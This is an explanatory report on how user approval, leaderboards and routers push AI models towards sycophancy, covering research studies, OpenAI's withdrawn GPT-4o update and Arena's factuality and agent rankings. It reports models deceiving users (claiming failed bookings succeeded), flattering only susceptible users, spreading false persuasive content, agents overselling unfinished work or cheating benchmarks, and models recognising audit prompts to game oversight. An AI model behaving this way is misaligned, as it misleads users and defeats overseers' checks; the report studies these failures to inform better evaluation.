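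The next table puts these results on one scale. For the arithmetic figure, Frick and colleagues predicted how often o1-mini and ChatGPT-4o would each beat the same older model, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts those predictions into a win rate for o1-mini over ChatGPT-4o.

| Advantage of one answer over the other | Approximate win rate |
|---|---|
| Very positive tone, one standard deviation, other style equal (LMArena) | 51% |
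| More agreeable, Community Alignment (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | 52% |
| Longer by one standard deviation (LMSYS) | 56% |
| More agreeable, Arena (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | 59% |
| Takes the user's side in a real conflict (Cheng and colleagues) | 59% |
| More agreeable about a wrong moral claim, Arena (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | At least 62% |
| Reasoning model over conversational model on arithmetic (Frick and colleagues) | 73% |

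The rows measure different things, and the two models in the last one differ in more than accuracy. Still, being better at a task that users can check seems to win more votes than being agreeable. This fits the earlier finding that routers trained on votes also do well on tests with gradable answers.

An error that users notice may hurt a model a lot, but errors are occasional, and agreeableness can help on many prompts. At least a quarter of the Arena conversations that Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled contained a claim by the user. Suppose a flattering model wins 59% of the votes on that quarter and half of the rest, for an overall win rate of about 52%. Suppose also that it makes extra errors and loses the vote whenever the user notices one. If users notice every error, mistakes on an extra 4% of prompts would cancel its advantage. If they notice one error in five, it can make mistakes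 on an extra 21% of prompts and still win about half the votes.

### Training a model on thumbs up

Ratings can also change the models themselves. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy, including biased feedback on users' work, increased as Anthropic trained Claude 2 against its preference model. But when they used the preference model only to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, two forms of sycophancy decreased. Optimising for approval had mixed effects because the preference model had learned to reward truthfulness as well as agreement.

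In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found much worse effects when approval was the only goal. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, talk to simulated users who rated the conversations. They then trained the model towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones, and repeated the process with the new model.

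In one setting, the model had to book a table or a ticket with a tool that always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model admitted it. After training, the model told the user that the booking had succeeded. In other settings it learned to support drug use or theft when users wanted encouragement, and to agree with users' political views, however extreme. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

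The researchers chose these settings because they expected problems, and they instructed the simulated users to reward harmful answers. To make the test more realistic, they changed the therapy-like conversations so that only some users rewarded harmful encouragement, and they showed the model notes about each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and treated everyone else properly. In one example, a chef confessed to shouting at his staff and his wife. The model urged him to work on his anger if the notes described him as independent, but blamed his staff and family if the notes described him as gullible.

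This is the most disturbing result for routing because it doesn't show up in an average. A model that behaves well with 98% of users would pass most inspections, and the other 2% would give it excellent ratings. A router with access to users' histories might produce the same pattern without any training, by learning which users rate a flattering model highly and sending them to it. This is an inference that assumes the router can identify those users and at least one model in its pool will flatter them.

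### Remedies that only partly worked

Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of it, the model's harmful behaviour decreased only slightly. But its scores on standard safety tests improved, which could give a provider false confidence.

The researchers also used another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings. In the booking task, the model being trained stopped lying about its success but learned to talk people out of booking. It told one user who wanted a film festival pass that subtitles could be tiring, and suggested watching a shorter film first. The filter missed this because the advice looked harmless on its own.

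Standard tests often missed the damage too. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on two measures of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Checking answers to the kinds of prompts used in training worked better when the harm was obvious. Outside testers usually can't do this because they lack those prompts. A router's operator has the real requests and answers, so it may be better able than outsiders to find a model that treats some users differently.

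### Winning customers, voters and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win choices between two messages, which is closer to a pairwise vote. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each task, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the winning version, and in a variant also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of each message.

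The experiments used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Another AI model checked the results for false or harmful content. The simulated people saw only the messages, so they couldn't compare a pitch with the product's true description. The table shows results for the variant.

| Model and task | Win rate against the untrained model | False content before training | False content after training |
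|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content increased in five of the six cases, despite instructions to the models to stay truthful. In the sixth, Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular, so a trade-off between popularity and accuracy isn't inevitable.

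The study's summary sounds more alarming than this, reporting that disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, which is the increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. It also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in election disinformation, but no model that El and Zou trained produced both results. In the detailed results, the vote gain is Llama's and the disinformation increase is Qwen's, and the two were trained by different methods. Llama's own increase in disinformation was slightly larger, at 26.2%, so the error doesn't exaggerate the effect.

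Llama's share of votes for its sales pitches rose by about six points, while false claims appeared in only about three more pitches per thousand. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something other than lying, such as livelier writing. Dishonesty seems to have been a side effect of the models learning to persuade, so a provider that watched only its win rate would find it hard to notice.

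El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), almost exactly the share the simulation had predicted. This is reassuring about the simulation, but only for that model and task.

### Approval without a vote

Providers can also train models on another AI model's judgements, which is cheaper than collecting votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether this avoids rewarding flattery. They asked Claude to write grading instructions for 20 desirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions still rewarded sycophancy. Those for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections, even when the mistakes were factual.

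Bhattacharjee and colleagues then trained a small Llama model on each set of instructions, and on a reversed set that rewarded the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the original instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, and those trained on the reversed ones in 36.9%. The gap was small but grew throughout training. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect. With 20 random values, the differences went in both directions.

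Placing a short profile of the user before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement already ranged from 0.2% to 48%. The users were invented and the questions were designed to invite flattery, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. Still, the models differ enough that a router could greatly change how much flattery people receive just by choosing between them.

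### No experiment with rival providers

In the rating experiments, no provider changed its model in response to the scores. Most participants used one model once, and no model lost traffic because of a bad rating. In the training experiments, a model learned from the ratings but did not compete against an independent model. During training, each message from El and Zou's models competed against another draft by the same model. Afterwards, the trained models competed against untrained copies of themselves.

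Simulated users also keep the same preferences however extreme the answers become. Real users may tire of flattery or stop using the service, and Naveed and Fain's results suggest that extra agreement may stop winning approval quite early, so training on simulated users could overstate how flattering models would become. A model trained alone might become less flattering than one whose provider is losing customers to a more agreeable competitor.

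To measure the effect of a satisfaction router, researchers would need several developers who each retrain a model on real users' ratings. In one version, a router would send more requests to the models with better ratings, and in the other, each model would keep a fixed share. If accuracy on questions that users can't check fell further in the first version, competition for traffic would be the likely cause. Until someone runs such an experiment, the closest evidence comes from companies that changed their models in response to real users, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

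## Cases from deployed AI services

OpenAI has described in some detail how users' approval affected ChatGPT, and its employees have told journalists more. In each case below, OpenAI was training its own models or choosing between them, and no router was moving traffic between rival companies. The cases are therefore evidence about what one provider does to win approval.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

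In April 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o. OpenAI trains such models by having them write answers, scoring the answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, among other things, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

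OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, although each change had looked beneficial by itself. In a hypothetical case, the main signal gives 0.8 to an answer that corrects the user and 0.6 to one that agrees, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If these ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the correction wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second new signal with the same scores and weight is added, agreement wins by 0.72 to 0.68. A developer who tested each new signal separately would have seen the correction win both times.

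User approval also influenced which version OpenAI released. Engineers built many versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving different groups of users different versions. Four employees said users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

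OpenAI's other test results were generally good too, but none of its pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than it acknowledged. It released HH anyway because the users who tried it had liked it.

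OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and complaints began at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when a user jokingly proposed a cafe for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI found that the model was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

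The test results and the complaints may both have been accurate. People who complain in public are not typical users, and many quieter users may have still liked HH. Users may also tire of praise over time. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

It isn't clear how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. In its second account, OpenAI says more cautiously that several changes may have combined and that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives a figure for the effect of any single change. Whichever change made HH flattering, users' approval in the A/B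 test outweighed the testers' doubts.

The withdrawal removed only some of the flattery, because OpenAI went back to a version from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too "sycophant-y". Going back further would have made the model worse at mathematics, science and coding. A router has the same problem because it chooses between whole models and can't take one model's accuracy without its flattery.

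OpenAI had released an update based on users' preferences before. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that users tended to prefer an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but that the company couldn't yet explain exactly how the new version's answers differed. A company that releases whatever users prefer can spread a trait that nobody there has identified.

### Harm that an average hides

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, or which crises would have happened anyway. But an A/B test of satisfaction would probably miss such harm even if it affected many people.

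After it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test on 100,000 people would include about 70 such users, too few to have much effect on the average rating. Some of them might also give excellent ratings, as the susceptible simulated users did in Williams and colleagues' training experiments.

Daily use can be just as misleading as satisfaction ratings. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because troubled people use chatbots more, but either way, a company that measures success by how often people return would count them among its most successful cases.

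### GPT-5 and the complaints about its tone

GPT-5 came with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length before answering. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the router learned from when users switched models, how often they preferred an answer, and measured correctness. User satisfaction was therefore only part of what the router learned from. Including correctness directly rewarded it for choosing the more accurate model, even where users couldn't tell the difference.

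OpenAI also trained its GPT-5 models to flatter less, using examples that would normally lead a model to agree too readily. On prompts designed to invite flattery, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. With web search on, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. OpenAI conceded that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction, but said the change also brought other measurable gains. OpenAI risked some approval for more honest answers, but it didn't publish the effect on satisfaction.

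Some users found GPT-5 colder and felt they had lost a friend when it replaced five older models in ChatGPT at once. Fortune (2025) reported that people missed older models they had treated as therapists, friends or romantic partners, and that many critics blamed the router. But GPT-5 would probably have seemed colder whichever version the router picked, because OpenAI had deliberately made it less effusive than GPT-4o. Bad routing is a better explanation for disappointing answers to hard questions, if the router sent those questions to the fast model.

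Altman soon announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, he added that OpenAI would watch usage as it decided how long to offer older models. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026. Its return is evidence that attached users had influence, but it doesn't show that they wanted wrong answers. They may have missed its familiar manner, or disliked losing, without notice, a product they were paying for.

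OpenAI also let users choose a personality for ChatGPT. One of the four offered at launch was "thoughtful and supportive", and all four met the company's internal standard for sycophancy. That suggests a provider can offer warmth without endorsing users' mistakes, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that a friendly style and endorsement have separate effects. However, OpenAI ran these tests itself and didn't report results for each personality.

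### When users prefer speed

The GPT-5 router increased the use of reasoning models. Altman said the share of free users who used one on a given day rose from less than 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. On 11 December 2025, about four months after launch, OpenAI stopped automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to the cheaper Go plan. After that, these users got the fast model unless they selected the slower reasoning model.

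The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarises Wired's reporting on why OpenAI rolled back the router. An unnamed source said that the router had reduced daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI told Wired that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience.

OpenAI may also have made the change to save money, since reasoning models are more expensive to run. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats it as a saving that many users wouldn't notice. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, which fits the cost explanation because they pay more, but also fits OpenAI's own explanation because they may ask harder questions and be more willing to wait. Both motives probably played a part.

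If the source is right, user behaviour pushed OpenAI away from its more capable models without any flattery. Users notice a delay immediately but may never learn that a slower answer would have been better. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2's reasoning model after it "observed users prefer faster responses", and it made another small cut in February after further testing. OpenAI says such changes aim for the best balance between quality and speed, and users can still select a longer thinking time.

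A router's operator can make exceptions for requests where user approval is a poor guide, provided the router can recognise them. OpenAI's router sent conversations showing signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which handled them better, regardless of ratings. In October 2025, OpenAI began sending these conversations to an improved fast model that it said performed equally well. When it withdrew the router for free users, it cited the newer fast model's better safety scores to justify removing this safeguard.

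OpenAI has since given users more control over the choice. Its help page describes automatic switching with GPT-5.5 as a setting users can turn on or off. With GPT-6, users can choose how much ChatGPT thinks.

### The push for users in late 2025

In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

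In early December, Altman declared a "code red" in another memo, which the Wall Street Journal obtained. According to Newsday, he wanted to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and better at adapting to each user, even if that delayed other products. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, cites a later Journal report that Altman also sought "better use of user signals" and wrote that OpenAI should top leaderboards like LM Arena (now Arena).

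The reports therefore support the claim that OpenAI wanted to make more use of user feedback, although Tangermann's account is second-hand and quotes only a few of Altman's words. Tangermann takes those words to mean that OpenAI was relying on user feedback even if this made its models more sycophantic, which goes further than the words themselves. "Better use" could also mean discounting thumbs-up ratings that reward flattery, or measuring satisfaction over a longer period, as OpenAI had promised in April.

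Altman's wish to top the leaderboard is the clearest sign in these cases that a vote-based ranking affects what a provider tries to do. It isn't evidence that the models became more flattering as a result, and OpenAI's release notes for the following months describe changes that could have affected flattery in either direction.

| Date in 2026 | Change to ChatGPT's fast model | Possible effect on flattery or accuracy |
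|---|---|---|
| 22 January | More conversational, with a tone that adapts to the context | Could make the model more agreeable, or only more natural |
| 10 February | More measured tone, with key information placed first | Probably less flattery |
| 3 March | More accurate answers and fewer caveats, in response to user feedback | More accuracy, unless users needed some of the caveats |
| 16 March | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe..." | Less pressure to continue the conversation |
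| 28 May | Easier to read, with fewer overlong answers | Probably little |

The third column is an interpretation, because the notes contain no sycophancy scores. The March changes are the most informative. OpenAI said the first directly reflected user feedback, and it made answers more accurate as well as smoother. The second removed phrases that encourage people to keep chatting, which a company that cared only about conversation length would presumably have kept.

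### Sycophancy scores and Arena ranks

If votes reward flattery, the models at the top of Arena's table might be unusually sycophantic, but this is hard to test. The providers' own figures are unsuitable, since OpenAI's fall from 14.5% to less than 6% compares two of its own models on prompts it designed. Independent benchmarks can disagree about which models are sycophantic, as they did about Gemini, so the choice of benchmark could determine the result.

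The number of leading models is also small. With ten models, two unrelated measures will show a correlation stronger than 0.63, in one direction or the other, about one time in 20.

Differences in ability are a more serious problem. Suppose a provider's new model gains 60 points on Arena because it is better at most tasks, but loses 10 because it flatters less. It will score 50 points above the old model. Someone who compared the two models' sycophancy scores with their Arena scores would conclude that voters dislike flattery, even though flattery won votes in this example. Adjusting for ability would help, but only if the measure of ability doesn't depend on votes.

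Comparing versions of the same model avoids much of this. OpenAI's A/B test of HH came close to such a comparison, because the competing versions were all variants of GPT-4o that had done well on tests of intelligence and safety. Users preferred HH, which later proved too flattering. But the versions differed in ways other than flattery, and neither OpenAI nor the Times gave the size of HH's lead, so nobody outside OpenAI can convert it to Arena points.

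### Router pressure and ordinary competition

OpenAI released HH to the public after it won its A/B test, with no router choosing between providers. OpenAI's existing desire for people to like ChatGPT and return to it was enough to produce this result. If a model behind a router like Max became more flattering, the router might therefore have had little to do with it, because the model's developer may also be trying to keep subscribers, win business customers and rise on a public leaderboard, all of which can reward a pleasing model.

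The GPT-5 launch is even harder to interpret, because OpenAI changed the models, their tone and the way of choosing between them on the same day, so users' reactions to each change can't be separated. Meta's Llama 4 entry on Arena is also inconclusive, because no routed traffic depended on it.

ChatGPT users knew that OpenAI was responsible for the flattery, so their public complaints embarrassed the company, which withdrew the update within days. If a router didn't reveal which model wrote an answer, the model's provider would escape much of that embarrassment, though the router's operator could still remove the model.

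In December 2025, OpenAI withdrew the router from free users but kept it for Plus subscribers, which allows a cleaner comparison. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the share of answers with factual errors rose from 6% to 7% among free users over the following month and fell from 5% to 4.5% among Plus subscribers. The difference between these changes would suggest that losing the router added 1.5 percentage points of error, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. OpenAI could use its own records to make the same comparison for sycophancy.

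That would measure only how a router changes the answers people get from one company's models. To find out how routing changes what rival providers build, researchers would need to track several providers from before a router launched, including some that later received much more of its traffic than others. They could then check whether the models of providers that came to depend on the router grew more agreeable over time than the other providers' models did. They would need the data from before the launch because a satisfaction router would send the most traffic to models that were already good at pleasing users.

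## Trials of ranking by something other than satisfaction

eBay, two US states and Arena have tried ranking with evidence other than users' votes or test scores, such as whether a buyer came back, whether a patient survived or whether a claim is true. Weighting wins by value, tuning models before a test and making producers rank their own models all still rely on votes or test scores.

### Counting buyers who stay silent

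Almost every eBay seller has a near-perfect score, partly because many disappointed buyers leave no feedback. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis therefore divided each seller's positive ratings by all their sales instead of only the rated ones. Suppose two sellers each make 1,000 sales. One gets 594 positive ratings and 6 negative, and the other gets 396 and 4. Both have a public score of 99%, but by the new measure they score 59% and 40%.

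eBay then tried the measure in its search results. For a random group of buyers, it gave sellers with a higher score on the new measure better positions. Those buyers were more likely to buy on eBay again than buyers who saw the usual order. The random choice of buyers makes this good evidence that silence contained information about quality.

A router's operator could also count unrated answers, but a missing rating would probably be less informative than on eBay, since few people rate a chatbot's answers even when they are pleased. Return visits are also a riskier measure of success for chatbots. An eBay buyer decides whether to come back after opening the parcel, whereas the people in Cheng and colleagues' live chats were more willing to return to the model that had misled them.

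### Surgeons' report cards

Ranking by measured outcomes doesn't depend on users being able to judge quality, but providers can game it too. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing similar figures that November. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were.

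The adjustment can include only what the state knows about a patient. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 ordinary patients with a 2% risk of death and 20 severely ill patients with a 10% risk, but the state estimates the second group's risk at 7%. The surgeon can expect 3.6 deaths, while the state predicts 3.0, so the surgeon looks 20% worse than average. The surgeon would look exactly average after refusing the 20 severe cases, without having improved.

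*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states between 1987 and 1994. After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were about 4–5% less ill than the trend elsewhere would predict, judging by their hospital use in the previous year. Heart attack patients showed no such change, which suggests that surgeons were selecting whom to operate on. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

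Heart attack patients became more likely to have bypass surgery, but all the extra operations went to people who hadn't been in hospital the year before. Among those who had, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points from 5.5%. The effect on deaths was statistically significant in only one of the two main analyses. Hospital spending rose by about 4%. One benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

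Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) concludes that report cards improve quality, and change which patients get surgery, only when they are public. By analogy, an accuracy score would do little good or harm if it didn't affect a model's traffic or reputation. If it did, providers would be tempted to avoid hard questions. A model behind a router can't send a user elsewhere, but it can refuse to answer or give an answer too vague to be wrong.

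### Waiting for the outcome, or predicting it

A router could ask for the rating later, once the user has filed the tax return or spoken to the friend. In the effort model, this raises verifiability, which gives providers a reason to put more work into accuracy. But many users won't reply, and those who do may differ from the rest. The rating may also arrive too late to help. Claude Opus 5.5 led Arena's text table for only four days in September, so a router following that table would have dropped the model before asking users to rate it a month later.

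*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to rate advice by its results without waiting for them. The researchers trained chatbots that advised simulated customers on which product to buy. When the customers rated the advice immediately, training raised their satisfaction but lowered the benefit they got, because the chatbots learned to hide what they didn't know about the products. When raters saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the advice, chatbots trained on their ratings served customers better, and a test with real people confirmed the improvement.

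This is encouraging evidence for predicted benefit as a training signal, but shopping is a favourable case. A simulator can easily show that a television lacks a feature the customer wanted. Rating advice about a quarrel would require predicting how a particular friend would react, based only on the user's side of the story.

### Checking the facts in real answers

Arena has the most direct alternative to satisfaction now in use. For the factuality ranking that it launched in July 2026, it picks past comparisons at random and extracts the separate claims in each answer. It keeps the claims that a web search could settle, and AI search agents estimate the probability that each one is true. The model whose claims have the higher average probability wins the comparison. Arena then finds the scores that minimise

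(1 − w) × (misfit to users' votes) + w × (misfit to fact checks),

where w is the weight given to factuality, 25% unless the reader changes it.

Arena checked more than two million claims this way. In ordinary text conversations, answers contained an average of five checkable claims, 87% of which were true, or roughly two false claims for every three answers. Votes and factuality had only a weak positive relationship, and most of the models that voters ranked highest lost points as Arena gave factuality more weight. OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models tended to rise or stay level, while Anthropic's and Google's stayed level or fell.

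The trend over time is more relevant to what voting rewards. Nearly every provider's models had become more popular with voters, but by July only OpenAI's had also become steadily more factual. Google's most factual models were still its old Gemini 2.5 series. This fits the worry that providers can gain approval without gaining accuracy, but it doesn't show that the votes caused the pattern. Flattery needn't be the reason either, since Arena notes that a long answer full of facts can seem thorough and win a vote while containing more errors.

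Providers have some ways around the method. Arena never penalises a model for making no checkable claims. If one model calls a weak business plan brilliant and its rival cites true figures about how often such businesses fail, the fact check is a tie. Because the method averages over claims, a provider could also offset an error by adding obvious truths, since one falsehood among ten claims lowers the score less than one among three. Arena relies on votes to penalise evasive answers, which is a reason to combine votes with fact checks instead of ranking by facts alone.

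Providers may not yet have much reason to respond to Arena's factuality ranking, because readers have to switch it on through the leaderboard's filters (Arena, *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, 2026).

### Experts and AI judges

Experts can spot errors that ordinary users miss, and they have less reason to enjoy a model's praise for someone else's work. But they are slow and expensive, and a user may not want a stranger to read a conversation about an illness or a divorce. Arena has tried a cheaper method, comparing models separately on "expert" prompts. This method selects difficult questions without checking whether the voters are qualified, although someone who asks a specialist's question is perhaps more likely to recognise a bad answer.

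AI judges cost less than human ones, but Arena found that they prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans prefer those answers. A router that used one provider's model as its judge could therefore favour that provider.

### Scoring agents by what they do

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task itself, for example by writing files and running commands. Its work leaves evidence that doesn't depend on opinion, such as a program that crashes. When Arena launched its agent leaderboard in June 2026, it replaced pairwise votes with a randomised trial. Arena assigns a model to each session at random, scores how the session goes and compares the models' average scores. It first averaged five signals into one score, and has since changed several of them, according to its log and Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Arena's announcements.

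| Signal at launch | What counted in the model's favour | Where the evidence came from | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final click on the task was "approve" | User | Renamed "Task Completion" in November, same measurement |
| Praise vs complaint | The user praised the work more often than they complained | User | None |
| Steerability | The user accepted the fix after correcting the agent | User | Since September, turns that needed no correction count too |
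| Bash recovery | The agent recovered quickly from a failed command | Computer's records | Since October, failures per command, as judged by an AI model |
| Tool hallucination | The agent didn't call tools that don't exist | Computer's records | Retired in November because such errors had become rare |

Three of the five signals came from the user's reactions, including "Task Completion", which despite its name records whether the user clicked "approve". Users can approve unfinished work if they don't notice what is missing, and Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing".

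The changes also show how easily a measure can reward the wrong thing. Under the original steerability rule, an agent that made ten mistakes and fixed nine when corrected would score 90%, while one that made a single mistake and failed to fix it would score zero. The bash signal had a similar flaw, since an agent that never made an error got no credit. Its replacement may also be flawed, because an agent could halve its failure rate by running one trivial command for every real one.

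In October, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index, which tracks agents that act without permission, claim work they haven't done or attribute to users choices they never made. The first version covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions, according to Arena, and relied on users' objections to identify failures. Since November, AI judges from several companies have read each sampled session in full, and a majority must agree before a session counts as a failure. According to Releasebot, measured failure rates generally rose, but the models' order stayed much the same. Users had evidently missed some failures, though part of the rise came from Arena clarifying its definitions at the same time. The stable order suggests that users missed failures at similar rates for most models.

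*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 transcripts and found severe overselling of results in 1.8% of sessions in a public dataset. Like the crises among ChatGPT users, such failures are too rare to affect an average rating much.

Tests with fixed answers don't settle which agent is best either. *Computer Agent Arena* collected 2,201 user votes on 12 agents and found that some rankings reversed those from standard benchmarks. Users may have preferred charming agents, or the benchmarks may have omitted the messy tasks people actually have. Agents can also cheat on benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that some searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task.

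Outcome measures work best where a machine can try out the product. Arena had AI agents use newly built applications to check that they worked, then trained a model on those results alone. The model gained 50 Arena points, enough to win about 57% of votes against a previously equal rival. So for software, rewarding what works can also please users. Arena now has a version of Max for agents and reports that it performs about as well as the top models at 37% lower cost.

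### An auction that pays for value

Routers can also change how providers earn money. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies how much computing a provider uses to produce each answer. Users pay for this computing, so providers have a reason to use more of it even when the improvement in the answer isn't worth the added price.

In one example, a user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02, and providers charge 25% more than their costs. One provider can be right 70% of the time at a cost of $0.25, or 90% of the time at a cost of $1. The more accurate answer is worth $0.40 more to the user but costs $0.75 more to produce. The provider still chooses the more accurate option because its profit rises from about $0.06 to $0.25 and its only rival is too expensive to win the user away.

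They propose an auction in which each provider bids a price and an expected quality. The provider offering the most value wins, and its payment depends on how much more value it offers than the runner-up. In the example, the rival's best offer is 50% accuracy at a cost of $0.50, creating $0.50 of value. Under the usual rule for such auctions, the first provider would win with its cheaper answer, worth $1.40 to the user, and receive $0.90. The user would keep $0.50, the same value the runner-up could have offered. Total value would rise from $0.80 to $1.15, but the provider would get all the gain and the user would be $0.05 worse off than before.

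Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that the auction produces the greatest total value. In their experiments with Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-based models, the current way of charging was up to 19% inefficient. No real providers took part, and a working auction would need a way to check the quality bidders promise. "Quality" can mean accuracy where answers are checkable and average user satisfaction where they aren't, so a provider could still win the auction on open-ended questions by flattering users.

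### How much an audit must count

The effort model, in which a provider's rating is v√a + s√f, gives a rough idea of how heavily a router would have to weight accuracy (a) against flattery (f). Suppose the router also audits some answers and gives the result, √a, a weight of w. The provider's score is then

(1 − w)(v√a + s√f) + w√a.

The audit makes accuracy more visible to the router and flattery less valuable. The provider puts at least half of its effort into accuracy once

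w ≥ (s − v) / (1 + s − v).

If users can seldom spot errors (v = 0.1) and have a moderate taste for flattery (s = 0.3), the audit has to make up about 17% of the score. For the provider to put 90% of its effort into accuracy, the audit has to make up 44%. These weights aren't comparable with Arena's 25%, which applies to a different formula.

The calculation assumes that providers treat audited requests the same as any others. A router could audit models by mixing prompts with known answers into real traffic, such as a question from an invented user who states a wrong date. These prompts are easy to mark, but a model might learn to recognise them and be accurate only on those. If it recognises a share r of the audit prompts, only the remaining 1 − r reward accuracy with real users.

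| Weight of the audit | Accuracy effort, no audits recognised | Half recognised | Nine in ten recognised | All recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 33% | 21% | 12% | 10% |
| 25% | 68% | 44% | 16% | 10% |
| 50% | 93% | 80% | 31% | 10% |

If the model recognises nine audit prompts in ten, the weight needed to direct half of its effort to accuracy rises from 17% to 67%. If it recognises them all, no mixture helps, and the router will also treat the model as accurate. Operators can avoid this by auditing a random sample of real answers after users have received them, as Arena does. The provider then can't tell which requests will be audited, but it can still tell which kinds of claim can be checked.

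### Requests with no outcome to measure

In 24% of Arena's text comparisons, neither answer contained a claim that a web search could settle. These must include many requests for an opinion on a poem or a moral choice. Advice about a friend or a boss may depend on facts that only the people involved know. Someone deciding whether to leave a job won't learn how the other choice would have turned out, even after ten years. Audits therefore have their largest gap on the requests where ratings are least reliable.

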